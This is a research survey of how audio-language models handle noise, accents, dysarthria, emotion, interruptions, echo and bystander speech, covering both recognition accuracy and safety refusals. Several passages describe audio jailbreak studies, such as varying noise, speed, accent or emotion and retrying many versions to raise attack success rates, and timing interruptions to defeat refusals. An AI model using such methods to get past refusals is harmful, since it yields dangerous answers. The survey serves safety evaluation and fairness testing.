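| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8 | −7.7 | −6.1 | −4.6 |

Ordinary noise can weaken refusals in some models. Machine noise nearly doubled SALMONN-13B's attack success rate. Mishearing is unlikely to explain the increase, because answers counted as successes only if they were both harmful and fairly long, but noise could also have raised the rate by making harmful answers longer. GPT-4o-Audio's rate hardly changed, so the test gives little support to OpenAI's anecdotal evidence, although the test used a different version of the model and did not include echoes or interruptions.

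The falls in attack success rate are harder to interpret, because Qwen2-Audio might have refused more often in noise or might have failed to understand the requests. Suppose a model understands all of 100 harmful requests in a quiet room and answers 10 of them. In noise it understands only 60 and answers 9. Its attack success rate falls from 10% to 9%, but the rate among the requests it understood rises from 10% to 15%. To tell refusal from misunderstanding, a tester also has to check whether the model understood each noisy request, for example by asking it in a separate conversation to repeat what the speaker said.

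To look for an explanation, Cheng and colleagues made two-dimensional plots of the internal representations of three of the models. In all three, the audio encoder's output grouped recordings by the type of change rather than by what the speaker said. By layer 8 of Qwen2-Audio's language model, the recordings had begun to group by meaning, and by layer 31 the altered recordings were close to the originals. In SALMONN-7B, they remained separate throughout. Foo and Lee found that refusals depend mostly on the middle and later layers, so damage that persists into those layers could plausibly interfere with refusals. But the plots cover only three models and do not show that the separation caused the harmful answers.

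The risk is greater if someone can keep trying. Cheng and colleagues made 32 versions of each of 262 harmful requests, combining noise with changes in speed, emphasis, and accent or emotion. When they counted an attack as successful if any version worked, the success rate rose from 13.3% to 48.8% for Qwen2-Audio and from 0.7% to 8.4% for GPT-4o-Audio. For the ten open models that Feng and colleagues tested, the average success rate rose from 7.1% to 22.3% when the researchers tried many versions with changes such as noise, reverberation, compression and added silence. Both studies compare one attempt with many, so their results show what a persistent attacker could achieve but are of little use for estimating the risk when someone asks once in a noisy room. An attacker can also design the noise for a particular model, which is a different and more serious threat.

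### Training on noise and cleaning the sound

The most direct remedy is to train models on noisy speech. The 680,000 hours of audio used to train Whisper included noisy recordings. Such training may explain why moderate noise now does little harm to many recognisers. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), random noise at 10 decibels had little effect on overall word error rates, but strong reverberation still raised them for some models.

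*EchoDistill* (2026) uses a model's own behaviour on clean audio to train it on noisy copies. On one model, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 62.9% in severe noise and by a point on clean audio, closing about a fifth of the gap between noisy and clean accuracy. The improvement over ordinary training with noisy audio ranged from 3.43 points for Qwen2.5-Omni to 0.04 for Step-Audio-2-mini.

Developers can also use speech enhancement to estimate which parts of a recording are noise and suppress them before the model receives the sound. This often makes speech more pleasant for people, but it can make recognition worse. *When De-noising Hurts* (2025) measured errors of meaning in medical speech. With random noise in the recording, enhancement raised Gemini's error rate from 11% to 58%. The harm was smaller with other kinds of noise. The paper suggests that modern recognisers may already handle noise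 well, so enhancement only removes useful detail, and that it may also leave distortions that people do not notice but that were absent from the recogniser's training data. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) reports that a newer tool, SAM-Audio, also makes recognition worse when it processes Bengali and English speech before Whisper.

Enhancement may still help if developers train the enhancer on realistic conditions. Saini and colleagues cite work, also involving Treble, in which training on more accurate room simulations cut recognition errors on real recordings by up to 38% compared with training on simpler ones. That result compares two ways of training an enhancer, so it does not show that enhancement works better than leaving the audio unprocessed. It makes sense to test this as Ivry and colleagues propose, by running the whole system with enhancement on and off, on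 both clean and noisy recordings, and measuring the added delay.

Better recognition may not restore refusals. A model that could not recognize a harmful request in noise might recognize it after audio enhancement and then answer it. Developers who add enhancement or otherwise improve recognition therefore need to repeat their safety tests as well as their accuracy tests.

If a word is missing entirely from the audio, the assistant has to ask for it. Ivry and colleagues cite evidence that models which answer questions well often fail to ask when essential information is missing. They score an assistant that guesses "fifteen Oak Street" as failing the test, even when the guess is right.

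## Accents, age, speech impairments and emotion

A model can misunderstand someone speaking in a quiet room over a good connection if their voice is unlike most voices in its training data. A speaker with a regional accent may pronounce one vowel the way most of those speakers pronounce another. People speaking a second language often keep the rhythm of their first. Children have shorter vocal tracts than adults, which raises the frequencies that distinguish vowels. In all these cases the audio encoder receives a clear sound, but it was trained on few examples linking that sound to the right word.

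Speech impairments can also affect timing. People who stutter repeat sounds or words, stretch them, or get stuck in silence before them, which is called a block. *On the Difficulty of Token-Level Modeling of Dysfluency and Fluency Shaping Artifacts* (2025) points out that recognisers learn mostly from fluent speech, where sounds follow each other smoothly and words form plausible sentences. Qwen3-Omni turns a two-second block in the middle of a request into 25 vectors of near silence. A system that answers when it detects silence, as ChatGPT's older voice mode did, could treat the block as the end of the request.

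Bafna and Wiesner (2025), in *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers*, found that language identification (LID) models often mistook accented second-language speech for the speaker's native language or a related one. Shuffling short stretches of the speech did not change the predictions of leading models, which suggests that they rely on brief combinations of sounds. If a voice system uses such a model to choose a speech recogniser, it could send a Korean speaker's English to a Korean recogniser.

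### Regional and second-language accents

The best-known evidence on unequal recognition predates audio-language models. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The study compared 2,141 clips from each group, matched by the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser was the most accurate, with error rates of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. More than half the words were wrong in 23% of Black speakers' clips, compared with 1.6% of white speakers' clips.

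Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the likely cause of the gap was the recognisers' acoustic models, the parts that link sounds to words, rather than differences in vocabulary or grammar. At least 98% of the words each group used were in the recognisers' vocabularies. The Black speakers' words were also easier for the language model GPT-2 to predict. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words it has to choose between, was 45 on the Black speakers' words and 55 on the white speakers'. The gap was just as large when people from both groups said identical phrases.

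The interviews came from different projects and places, so recording conditions could have contributed. But error rates also varied among the Black speakers. In Rochester, where they used the fewest features of African American Vernacular English, the median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. In Princeville, North Carolina, where they used the most, it was 38%.

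These figures describe products from 2019, and recognisers have improved a great deal since. *Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gaps between accents in Britain. The researchers, who work at the bank NatWest, recorded 90 people reading questions about their spending, with 20 to 26 speakers in each of four accent groups. The table shows word error rates averaged over the original recordings and five kinds of simulated poor sound.

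| Recogniser | Non-British (%) | Scottish (%) | Southern English (%) | Other British (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-ASR, whole recordings | 10.2 | 11.4 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR, one-second pieces | 12.8 | 22.2 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| Cohere | 14.5 | 14.8 | 15.8 | 16.1 |
| Whisper Turbo | 14.9 | 16.1 | 18.2 | 17.8 |
| Nemotron | 18.1 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 19.7 |

Most of the gaps are under four points, and southern English speakers had the highest error rate in two of the five rows. With so few speakers, some of these differences could come from individual speakers. In a group of 23, one speaker with an error rate 25 points above the rest would raise the group's average by about a point.

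The large gap for Scottish speakers appeared only when Qwen3-ASR, a recogniser built on a language model, transcribed speech in near real time, so a developer who tested only whole recordings would have missed it. With whole recordings, its error rate for Scottish speech was 11.4%, in line with the other groups. When it received the audio one second at a time, that rate nearly doubled, while the other groups' rates rose by one to three percentage points.

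Haq and colleagues also passed the transcripts to a text model that turned each question into a database query with five fields. Even with clean audio, 21.9% of the queries were wrong, most often in the time period. Some mistakes were obvious to the customer, as when one recogniser transcribed a question about spending at Tesco as "Hi Monte Santesco last year" and the assistant gave no answer. But recognisers also transcribed "60" as "sixteen" or "six", so the assistant could give a confident answer about the wrong number of days.

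### Children, older speakers and stuttering

There is less evidence on children. *Reasoning Beyond Transcription* (Okocha, Grant and Liu, 2026) tested eight audio-language models on interviews with 22 children who stutter. Each model received a whole interview, including the adult's questions, and had to decide whether a written statement followed from what the child had said, contradicted it or did neither. The best of the eight, Qwen2.5-Omni, was right 68.1% of the time, while a cascade of Whisper and a text model from the Qwen family scored 73.9%. The difference amounts to about 12 of the 207 statements.

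The choice of text model mattered more than whether the system used a transcript. With the same Whisper transcripts, a Llama model scored 56.0% and a Mistral model 46.9%. Several audio-language models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, partly because they almost always answered that the statement followed. Okocha and colleagues report that heavier stuttering made reasoning worse, but average accuracy did not fall steadily. It was 54% for the most fluent quarter of the recordings, 66% for the third quarter and 53% for the least fluent. The study has no comparison group of children who do not stutter, so it cannot separate the effects of age and stuttering.

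Adults' voices can also become hoarser, quieter or slower with age, but these studies provide little evidence of how well models understand healthy older people. Koenecke and colleagues matched their groups by age, so their averages cannot show the effect of age. Studies of people with Parkinson's disease include many older speakers, but they measure the effects of illness as well as ageing.

There is more data on interrupted speech, though most of it is synthetic. In *VocalBench-DF*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025) used a synthesiser to add repeated sounds and words, fillers such as "um", or silent pauses to 2,300 factual questions. They divided each model's accuracy on the altered questions by its accuracy on the fluent ones. A model that answered 50 of 100 fluent questions correctly, and 40 of the same 100 after alteration, would score 80%.

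| System | Repetitions (% kept) | Fillers (% kept) | Pauses (% kept) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi-Audio | 87 | 97 | 99 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 85 | 95 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 85 | 94 | 95 |
| Whisper with GPT-4o (cascade) | 83 | 96 | 94 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 72 | 81 | 84 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 53 | 74 | 81 |

Repetitions did the most damage, perhaps because they break up words, while pauses leave them intact. Liu and colleagues conclude that audio-language models lag behind both people and cascades, because the models kept 82% of their accuracy across all nine speech and noise conditions, compared with 95% for the cascade and 97% for people. The comparison with people is misleading, though, because the human raters judged whether they could make out the meaning and didn't answer the questions. Several newer models also did better than the cascade on repetitions.

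Randomly inserted repetitions are a rough imitation of stuttering, which also includes stretched sounds and tense blocks. The models also received finished recordings, so the high scores for pauses do not show that a live assistant would wait for the speaker to continue.

### Dysarthria

Dysarthria is a speech impairment caused by poor muscle control, which can result from cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease or a stroke. It can make speech slurred, slow, nasal or uneven. Some of the same conditions also make it hard to type or use a touchscreen, so voice control may be least accurate for the people who would benefit most from it.

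In September 2025, Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial services on 732 recordings from eight people. These are the word error rates for six of them:

| Service | Mild (%) | Moderate (%) | Severe (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 17.9 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.4 | 25.5 | 66.0 |
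| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3 | 22.5 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6 | 31.6 | 68.8 |
| Whisper Large V3 | 1.6 | 17.7 | 52.9 |
| AssemblyAI | 1.7 | 18.2 | 51.8 |

GPT-4o was the most accurate on mild dysarthria, but the two conventional recognisers did better than all four audio-language models on severe dysarthria. A strong language model can use context to work out unclear words only if it recognises enough of the words around them. GPT-4o also sometimes transcribed severely affected English speech in another language, an error similar to those of the language identifiers that Bafna and Wiesner studied.

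Only two of the speakers had mild dysarthria and two had moderate dysarthria, so the table is a poor guide to how well a service would work for a particular person. Among the four speakers with severe dysarthria, the average error rate ranged from 49% to 78%.

*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 11,218 recordings from 437 people who had Parkinson's disease, motor neurone disease (ALS), cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. Without extra training, the best systems had similar word error rates, at 13.4% for Qwen3-ASR, 13.8% for Qwen3-Omni and 14.4% for Whisper. These are averages across speakers of every severity, and errors rose sharply with severity in all the models. A model's average can therefore look acceptable even if it fails the most severely affected speakers.

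### Whether a voice changes what a model refuses

A model might also give a different safety response to the same request when the speaker sounds different. Before releasing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI trained it on varied input voices so that its behaviour would not depend on who was speaking. OpenAI then tested this with synthetic speech generated from its own 3 system voices and 27 English voice samples from men and women from many countries.

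GPT-4o did "marginally but not significantly worse" with the varied voices on four sets of questions, two testing knowledge and two testing common sense or text continuation. OpenAI also played it an internal set of conversations to check whether the voice affected when it complied or refused, and found no variation between voices.

Later studies of other models did find differences. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, for the ICASSP 2026 speech conference) tested the effect of emotion while keeping the words and the speaker's voice the same. The researchers synthesised 8,320 recordings of 520 harmful requests, each in a neutral tone and in five emotions at three intensities. They used an emotional recording only if at least three people agreed on its emotion and intensity. GPT-4o then judged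 whether each model's answer was harmful. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for eight of the ten models tested.

| Model | Typed (%) | Neutral voice (%) | Lowest emotion (%) | Highest emotion (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 (angry) | 0.4 (sad) |
| Qwen2-Audio | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 (angry) | 2.8 (sad) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.8 (angry) | 4.8 (disgusted) |
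| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 3.1 (sad) | 8.0 (angry) |
| SpeechGPT | 19.0 | 17.5 | 12.8 (angry) | 16.4 (sad) |
| SALMONN-7B | 23.7 | 34.2 | 21.7 (fearful) | 32.2 (happy) |
| Typhoon-Audio | 45.2 | 64.0 | 67.5 (fearful) | 71.8 (angry) |
| SALMONN-13B | 48.5 | 72.9 | 70.8 (angry) | 81.0 (disgusted) |

No single emotion was the most dangerous for every model. For SpeechGPT and SALMONN-7B, a neutral voice drew more unsafe answers than any emotional one, while Qwen2.5-Omni's results hardly changed across emotions. The effect was clearest in MiniCPM-o-2.6, which answered unsafely to 3.3% of the 520 requests (about 17) in a neutral voice and 16.9% (about 88) in a very angry one. This difference is too large to be explained by chance.

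Feng and colleagues also conclude that medium-intensity emotion is often the most dangerous, but the evidence for this is weaker. For each model, they looked at the emotion that produced the most unsafe answers, and medium intensity was the worst level in five of the ten models. In one of those five, the margin over the next level was a single request.

Refusals and unsafe answers sometimes fell together. When requests were angry instead of neutral, the share of SALMONN-7B's answers without a standard refusal phrase rose from 83% to 91%, but the share that were unsafe fell from 34% to 22%. The model may have misunderstood the angry requests or given useless answers. A test that only searched for phrases such as "I cannot do this" would have recorded a loss of safety.

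*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* compared how severe the answers to the same harmful requests were when only the synthetic voice changed. In its charts, Phi-4's answers differed most in severity between African accents and English or American ones, and Qwen2-Audio's between Indian accents and American or Australian ones. The single label for African accents covers many ways of speaking English. The 2026 overview *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* cites a study by Li and colleagues in which changing attributes such as a voice's age and gender substantially increased unsafe answers.

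### Why the results differ

These studies' results differ partly because they tested different models. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o specifically to behave the same way for different voices, while models such as SALMONN were already bad at refusing harmful speech. Emotion made almost no difference to Qwen2.5-Omni, so OpenAI's result is plausible. But accent and emotion are also different changes, so a model unaffected by the speaker's country could still be affected by an angry or frightened voice.

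If a speech synthesiser garbles words more often in some accents than in others, testers can mistake its errors for an effect of the accent. *RVCBench* (2026) measured how accurately voice-cloning programs reproduce the words they are given. One program, Higgs, had a word error rate of 8% for English voices, 19% for American, 43% for Canadian and 44% for Indian. Some accents had only one speaker, and the speech recogniser that scored the clips may also have been less accurate for some accents.

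Results can differ widely between natural and synthetic speech. In *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (2025), models gave unsafe answers to about 2.5% of requests in natural accents and 11.4% in synthetic ones, although the accents that caused the most trouble differed between the two sets. Synthetic speech could also hide a real effect of accent. OpenAI's voices came from real speakers, but a synthesiser may soften an accent, and the test questions kept the grammar of the original written text.

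A test also needs enough requests to detect a difference. Suppose 7% of a model's answers are unsafe with standard voices and 10% with accented ones. A tester would need about 1,350 requests in each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. OpenAI's description doesn't give the number of requests, so its finding of no variation could mean that there was no difference or that the test was too small to find one. Averages can also hide a problem with one accent. If the unsafe rate doubled from 7% to 14% for only one of 27 voices, the average for all 27 would rise by less than 0.3 percentage points.

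Differences between accents or emotions in a test can also come from the particular voices used or from chance. In JALMBench, Qwen2-Audio's rate of unsafe answers doubled when the testers switched from one American voice to another. A test with only one or two voices per accent therefore can't separate the effect of the accent from other features of those voices. Feng and colleagues kept the speaker the same, which makes the large differences they found more convincing. But Gemini 2.0 Flash's rise from 3.1% for neutral speech to 4.8% for disgusted speech could still be due to chance, particularly because disgust had the highest rate of the five emotions.

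### Worse service and unequal protection

Recognition errors can make a service slow, unreliable or impossible to use for some groups. They also affect how people feel about the service and themselves. *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) found that recognition failures could make African American users feel othered.

A separate harm arises when a safety system is less accurate for some groups. It might block more of their harmless requests. For example, "balm" and "bomb" sound almost the same in some American accents, so a monitor using a faulty transcript might block someone who asked how to make lip balm. The system might also miss more dangerous requests from these groups, as well as more signs that a speaker is at risk.

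Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful requests when the recogniser transcribes the key word correctly, and none when it doesn't. If the recogniser gets that word right 95% of the time for one group and 80% for another, the monitor's recall is 90% for the first group and 76% for the second. If the second group makes up a tenth of users and both groups make harmful requests equally often, overall recall is still 89%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would see little sign of the problem.

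A model can recognize two speakers' words equally accurately and still refuse one speaker more often, so equal word error rates do not show that it treats them equally. Evaluators need to report the word error rate, attack success rate and benign refusal rate separately for each group.

### Training, adaptation and confirmation

Training on more varied speech has produced the largest measured gains. Moure and colleagues trained Voxtral, an open audio-language model, further on dysarthric speech, which cut its word error rate from 13.9% to 6.7%. They tested it only on speakers who were not in the training data, so the improvement was not limited to the voices it was trained on. The same method lowered the error rate of a small Gemma model from 30.2% to 20.4%.

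The gains for accents were smaller. Haq and colleagues trained two recognisers on British-accented financial questions. Nemotron's word error rate fell from 18.2% to 16.1%, and the gap between its best and worst accent groups narrowed from 2.3 to 1.5 points. On clean audio, the share of correct database queries rose from 75.5% to 78.2%. Parakeet's accent gap narrowed from 2.7 to 1.7 points, but its overall accuracy barely changed and its share of correct queries did not improve. Because the training material was financial, some of Nemotron's improvement may have come from learning banking vocabulary.

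*Late Breaking Results* (2026) describes a robot controller trained on commands in 22 synthetic voices. Switching from those voices to ten whose accents were new to the controller lowered its success rate from 89.2% to 85.4% on one set of tasks and from 86.0% to 84.8% on another. These small drops are encouraging, but we can't tell how much the variety of training voices helped without a comparison with a controller trained on fewer.

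Describing the speaker to the model works much less well. Moure and colleagues told ten audio-language models about the speaker's diagnosis and its effects on their speech. This usually made no difference or increased errors, and in the two models they checked, giving another person's details worked no better than giving the speaker's own. When Alsayegh and Masood gave GPT-4o a simpler instruction, to transcribe the English speech word for word, its error rate on severe dysarthria fell from 60.1% to 52.9%, mainly because it stopped switching into other languages. The instruction did not consistently help the Gemini models.

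A system can also adapt to one person. Moure and colleagues cite a system based on Gemini 2.5 Flash that reached a word error rate of about 5% on dysarthric speech after receiving a few examples of the same speaker's voice. That figure comes from a different test set, so it is not directly comparable with Voxtral's 6.7%. With this approach, users have to record themselves, which can be tiring for someone with a speech impairment, and the service has to handle their voice data.

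When a mistake would matter, an assistant can repeat the uncertain part and ask the speaker to confirm it. In the NatWest test, an assistant that had heard "60" as "sixteen" could have asked "Did you mean 16 days?" and let the customer correct it, although Haq and colleagues did not measure the effect of such questions. Asking only when confidence is low might miss this kind of mistake, because a recogniser can assign high confidence to a wrong transcription. The assistant could instead always confirm amounts, dates and names before acting on them. But spoken confirmation would be exhausting for someone whose words the system gets wrong half the time, and the system might mishear the answer too. For people who can use a screen, displaying the request with a button to accept it would avoid the need to speak again.

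## Interruptions, echo and other people's speech

A voice system can transcribe every word correctly and still act on the wrong request, because it answered too early, picked up sound from its own loudspeaker or mistook a bystander for the user. These mistakes can do more harm when the system can take actions as well as talk. In May 2026 OpenAI described a spoken assistant that the property site Zillow was building, which could search for homes and "schedule a tour for Saturday". Suppose such an agent has a booking tool that takes an address, a day and a time and reserves a viewing. In a text chat, the agent receives finished messages from one account, but on a call the system has to work out from a continuous stream of sound where each request ends and who made it.

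### Deciding when a turn has ended

The simplest way to detect the end of a speaker's turn uses a voice activity detector, a small program that estimates whether each short slice of sound contains speech. Once the detector has found silence for a set time, say 0.6 seconds, the system treats the turn as over and the model starts to answer. If a caller says "book the two o'clock viewing on Saturday", stops for 0.8 seconds to look at a calendar, and adds "no, Sunday", an agent with a 0.6-second limit may already be booking Saturday. A limit of 1.5 seconds would have prevented the mistake but delayed every reply in the call by at least 1.5 seconds. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live*, its older voice models could also mistake background noise for the end of a turn.

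Better detectors also use the speaker's words and intonation. "Book the viewing on" is unfinished, however long the silence after it. *TurnBench* (2026) compared 14 systems on conversations between two people. The strongest, which uses voice activity projection, detected 84.5% of turn endings, with a median delay of 368 milliseconds. It detected 94.5% of interruptions, but with a median delay of 994 milliseconds.

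Commercial voice systems differ widely in how often they talk over people. In *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a simulated customer made phone calls to agents built on three voice models released between December 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5 started speaking before the customer had finished on 14% of turns, Google's Gemini Live on 21% and xAI's Grok on 84%. In one call the customer began "Hi, I have two problems", and Gemini said "Hello!" in the middle of the last word.

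### Handling an interruption

When someone speaks during a reply, the system has to decide whether to stop. If it stops, it must silence the loudspeaker, discard any generated audio it hasn't played, and answer the new request. It should keep talking through a backchannel, a short sound such as "mm-hmm" that shows the listener is following.

Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5*, tested how five systems make this choice. While each system was talking, they played it one of 200 interruptions, 99 backchannels, 100 remarks to another person or 100 snippets of background speech in a different voice. All the speech was synthetic. GPT-4o then classified the system's behaviour from a transcript of what it said next. The table shows how often each system correctly answered the interruptions and carried on through everything else.

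| System | Answered interruption (%) | Seconds to stop | Carried on through backchannel (%) | Carried on through remark to another person (%) | Carried on through background speech (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 78 | 0.23 | 70 | 2 | 4 |
| Freeze-Omni | 72 | 1.42 | 80 | 25 | 25 |
| Moshi | 50 | 1.16 | 6 | 19 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | 33 | 2.20 | 93 | 99 | 30 |
| Nova Sonic (Amazon) | 24 | 2.25 | 98 | 90 | 98 |

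These versions have since been superseded, but their results show a trade-off between stopping for the user and ignoring other speech. GPT-4o Realtime stopped within a quarter of a second for almost any voice, and it answered background speech (93%) more often than it answered the user's interruptions. Nova Sonic talked through 71% of genuine interruptions, and its high scores in the last three columns may reflect the same tendency, because a system that never stopped talking would score 100% in all three. Gemini showed some ability to tell the cases apart. It ignored 99% of remarks to another person but only 55% of interruptions, although both were in the user's voice.

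In early 2026, voice agents still often failed to ignore backchannels, coughs and speech meant for someone else. Ray and colleagues found that Gemini correctly ignored them 54% of the time, Grok 57% and gpt-realtime-1.5 6%. However, gpt-realtime-1.5 was the only one of the three that reliably responded when it should have.

A system can decide sooner if it doesn't wait for the interruption to finish. An opening like "No, wait, I meant" is enough to show that the agent should stop. With *HiThink Turn* (2026), a control module that acts on such openings, successful responses to interruptions rose from 89% to 98%, and the average time to a decision fell from 3.4 seconds to 1.3 seconds.

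Tests with a single interruption probably overstate how well systems handle interruptions in a long call. In *MTR-DuplexBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), the open model Moshi handled 72.5% of interruptions correctly in the first round of a conversation but averaged 54.2% over ten rounds. Freeze-Omni fell from 76.0% to 56.6%. *FD-Bench* (Peng, Chao and colleagues, 2025) used 293 simulated conversations with 1,200 interruptions and found that three open models sometimes failed to respond at all when interruptions were frequent.

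### The device's own voice

A phone on speaker plays the agent's voice into the room, and the microphone picks it up again. Unless something removes it, the system receives its own words along with the user's. Echo cancellation works because the device knows exactly what it is playing. The microphone signal is a sum:

microphone = user's speech + noise + echo

The echo is a set of delayed, weakened copies of the loudspeaker signal, one for each path through the room. If x(t) is the sample played at time t, the canceller estimates the echo as

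estimated echo(t) = h₀x(t) + h₁x(t − 1) + h₂x(t − 2) + …

and subtracts it from the microphone signal. Each h is the strength of the copy that arrives after that many samples. At 16,000 samples a second, covering reflections that arrive up to 0.2 seconds late takes 3,200 of these values. The canceller learns them while only the loudspeaker is active, by adjusting them until as little sound as possible is left over.

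The estimate goes wrong when the room changes faster than the canceller can adapt, for instance when someone picks up the phone. A cheap loudspeaker at full volume also distorts the sound, so the echo is no longer a simple sum of copies. If the user talks while the loudspeaker is playing, the canceller can treat the user's voice as an error in its estimate and adjust the values in the wrong direction. Many cancellers therefore stop adapting while the user and the system are both speaking, as they are during an interruption.

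Suppose the echo reaches the microphone 10 decibels louder than the user's voice because the loudspeaker is centimetres away. A canceller that removes 30 decibels leaves the echo 20 decibels below the user's voice, which is usually harmless. If the user moves the phone and the reduction drops to 10 decibels, the echo is as loud as the user. The agent might then say "I can book Saturday at two or Sunday at three", detect the echo as speech, and interrupt itself. Worse, it might take "book Saturday at two" as the user's answer. Devices often add a suppressor that mutes the remaining echo, but it can also mute a user who says "no, wait" while the agent is talking.

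OpenAI's card for GPT-4o lists "echoes in the input audio" among the conditions that weakened safety behaviour, but does not specify whether these are reflections of the user's voice or the device's own output. The tests by Lin and colleagues and by Ray and colleagues do not mix the system's own voice back into its input, so a good score on them is not evidence that a product won't respond to its own voice on speakerphone.

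### Why an interruption might weaken a refusal

OpenAI observed that interruptions weakened GPT-4o's safety behaviour but did not explain why. One plausible cause is the conversation record that the model uses to produce its next reply.

A voice model can generate speech faster than the loudspeaker plays it. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the model generates "A small dose of each is usually fine, but not if you have been drinking". The user interrupts after hearing "fine". If the conversation record keeps the whole sentence, the model may act as if the user heard the warning and never repeat it.

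The obvious fix is to trim the record to the words that were played, but this creates a different risk. If a refusal that begins "I can see why you'd want to do that, but I can't help" is cut off before "but", it reads like the start of an agreement, and a language model tends to continue in the direction of the preceding text. Both explanations are hypotheses, which could be tested by interrupting a refusal, following it with a related request, and comparing the result with the same conversation uninterrupted.

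The nearest published test is reassuring but doesn't do this. Zhang and colleagues built 100 conversations of ten rounds each from a set of 520 harmful spoken requests, and ran them with and without an interruption in every round. The refusal rate barely moved:

| System | No interruptions (%) | Interrupted every round (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Moshi | 91.0 | 90.7 |
| Freeze-Omni | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| VocalNet | 99.1 | 99.4 |
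| Cascade with GPT-4o | 97.2 | 97.8 |

Each round contained an unrelated request, so no user followed up on an interrupted refusal. VocalNet and the cascade cannot listen while they speak, and the researchers assumed that both would stop immediately when interrupted. Moshi's figure may also overstate its safety, because the judge checked only whether an answer avoided harmful content. Moshi followed just 42% of ordinary instructions over ten rounds, so some of its safe answers may have been useless.

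*DuplexJail* (Roh, Chandran and colleagues, 2026) found that the timing of spoken attacks changed how often four open full-duplex models complied with harmful requests, and that the effect differed between models. The interruptions in these attacks were written to defeat refusals, so the results are weak evidence of how the models handle a user who coughs or says "hang on". OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) says that testers tried audio perturbations on the new models, but reports no separate result for interruptions.

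### Whose words they are

Return to the caller arranging a viewing. The agent asks whether two o'clock on Saturday would suit. Before the caller can reply, her partner tells a child in the same room "yes, three o'clock is fine", and the agent books three o'clock. A television could do the same, as could a second person on the line who asks to cancel. No one has misheard anything. All the voices arrive in one signal, and nothing in the signal marks which words have the caller's authority. (An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in a video or song, which is a separate problem.)

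A transcript can hide the mistake. If the recogniser transcribes both voices without speaker labels, the partner's words look like the caller's answer. If it leaves out the quieter voice, as Whisper nearly always did in Mangla's tests, the agent avoids this error but has no sign that someone else was prompting the caller.

Loudness doesn't reliably show who is speaking to the agent. Lin and colleagues made the remarks to another person 8 decibels quieter than the user's ordinary speech, and the background speech 15 decibels quieter and muffled. Gemini ignored nearly all the remarks but answered 70% of the fainter background speech. In one of Ray and colleagues' calls, the customer told someone else "give me a moment" while Gemini was confirming an exchange, and Gemini stopped in response and said "Sure, take your time". This was harmless, but if the customer had said "yes" to the other person,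 the same mistake would have completed the exchange.

A developer could have the agent obey only the first voice it hears. This suits a phone call from an account holder, but it would fail if a child started the call and a parent took over. It is also unsuitable for a smart speaker in a shared kitchen or meeting room. *Duplex-MPE* (2026) notes that tests such as Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5 assume one designated user, and it aims to test assistants that serve several people. Such an assistant must work out whom each remark is addressed to and whether to respond, instead of ignoring everyone but its owner.

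Speakers also correct themselves aloud. Someone who changes "Saturday" to "Sunday" leaves both days in the recording, whereas someone typing can delete the first. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) tests how models handle such corrections, using 452 unscripted conversations, about 15 hours of real recordings that also include hesitation and cross-talk. OpenAI reports that GPT-Realtime-2 scores 13.8% higher on it than gpt-realtime-1.5. The test also covers memory, instructions and consistency, so the gain could have come from any of these.

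### Whether the task gets done

An agent can take turns politely and still book the wrong viewing, so Ray and colleagues, most of whom work for Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, scored the result of each call. The 278 tasks came from retail, airline and telecoms service, and included exchanging an item and changing a flight. A call counted as a success only if the business's database ended in the correct state and the agent had told the customer what it needed to.

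GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. The voice agents completed between 31% and 51% on clear calls without interruptions, and between 26% and 38% on realistic ones. On the 114 retail tasks, the researchers also added each kind of difficulty separately:

| Retail calls | Google (%) | OpenAI (%) | xAI (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear call | 45 | 71 | 48 |
| With noise | 40 | 67 | 46 |
| With varied accents | 44 | 60 | 30 |
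| With interruptions and stray speech | 33 | 57 | 52 |
| All of these | 30 | 45 | 39 |

Interruptions, backchannels, coughs and remarks to other people lowered the Google and OpenAI agents' scores more than noise or accents did, even though every word was clear. The xAI agent's score rose by four points, or about five tasks, which could easily be chance.

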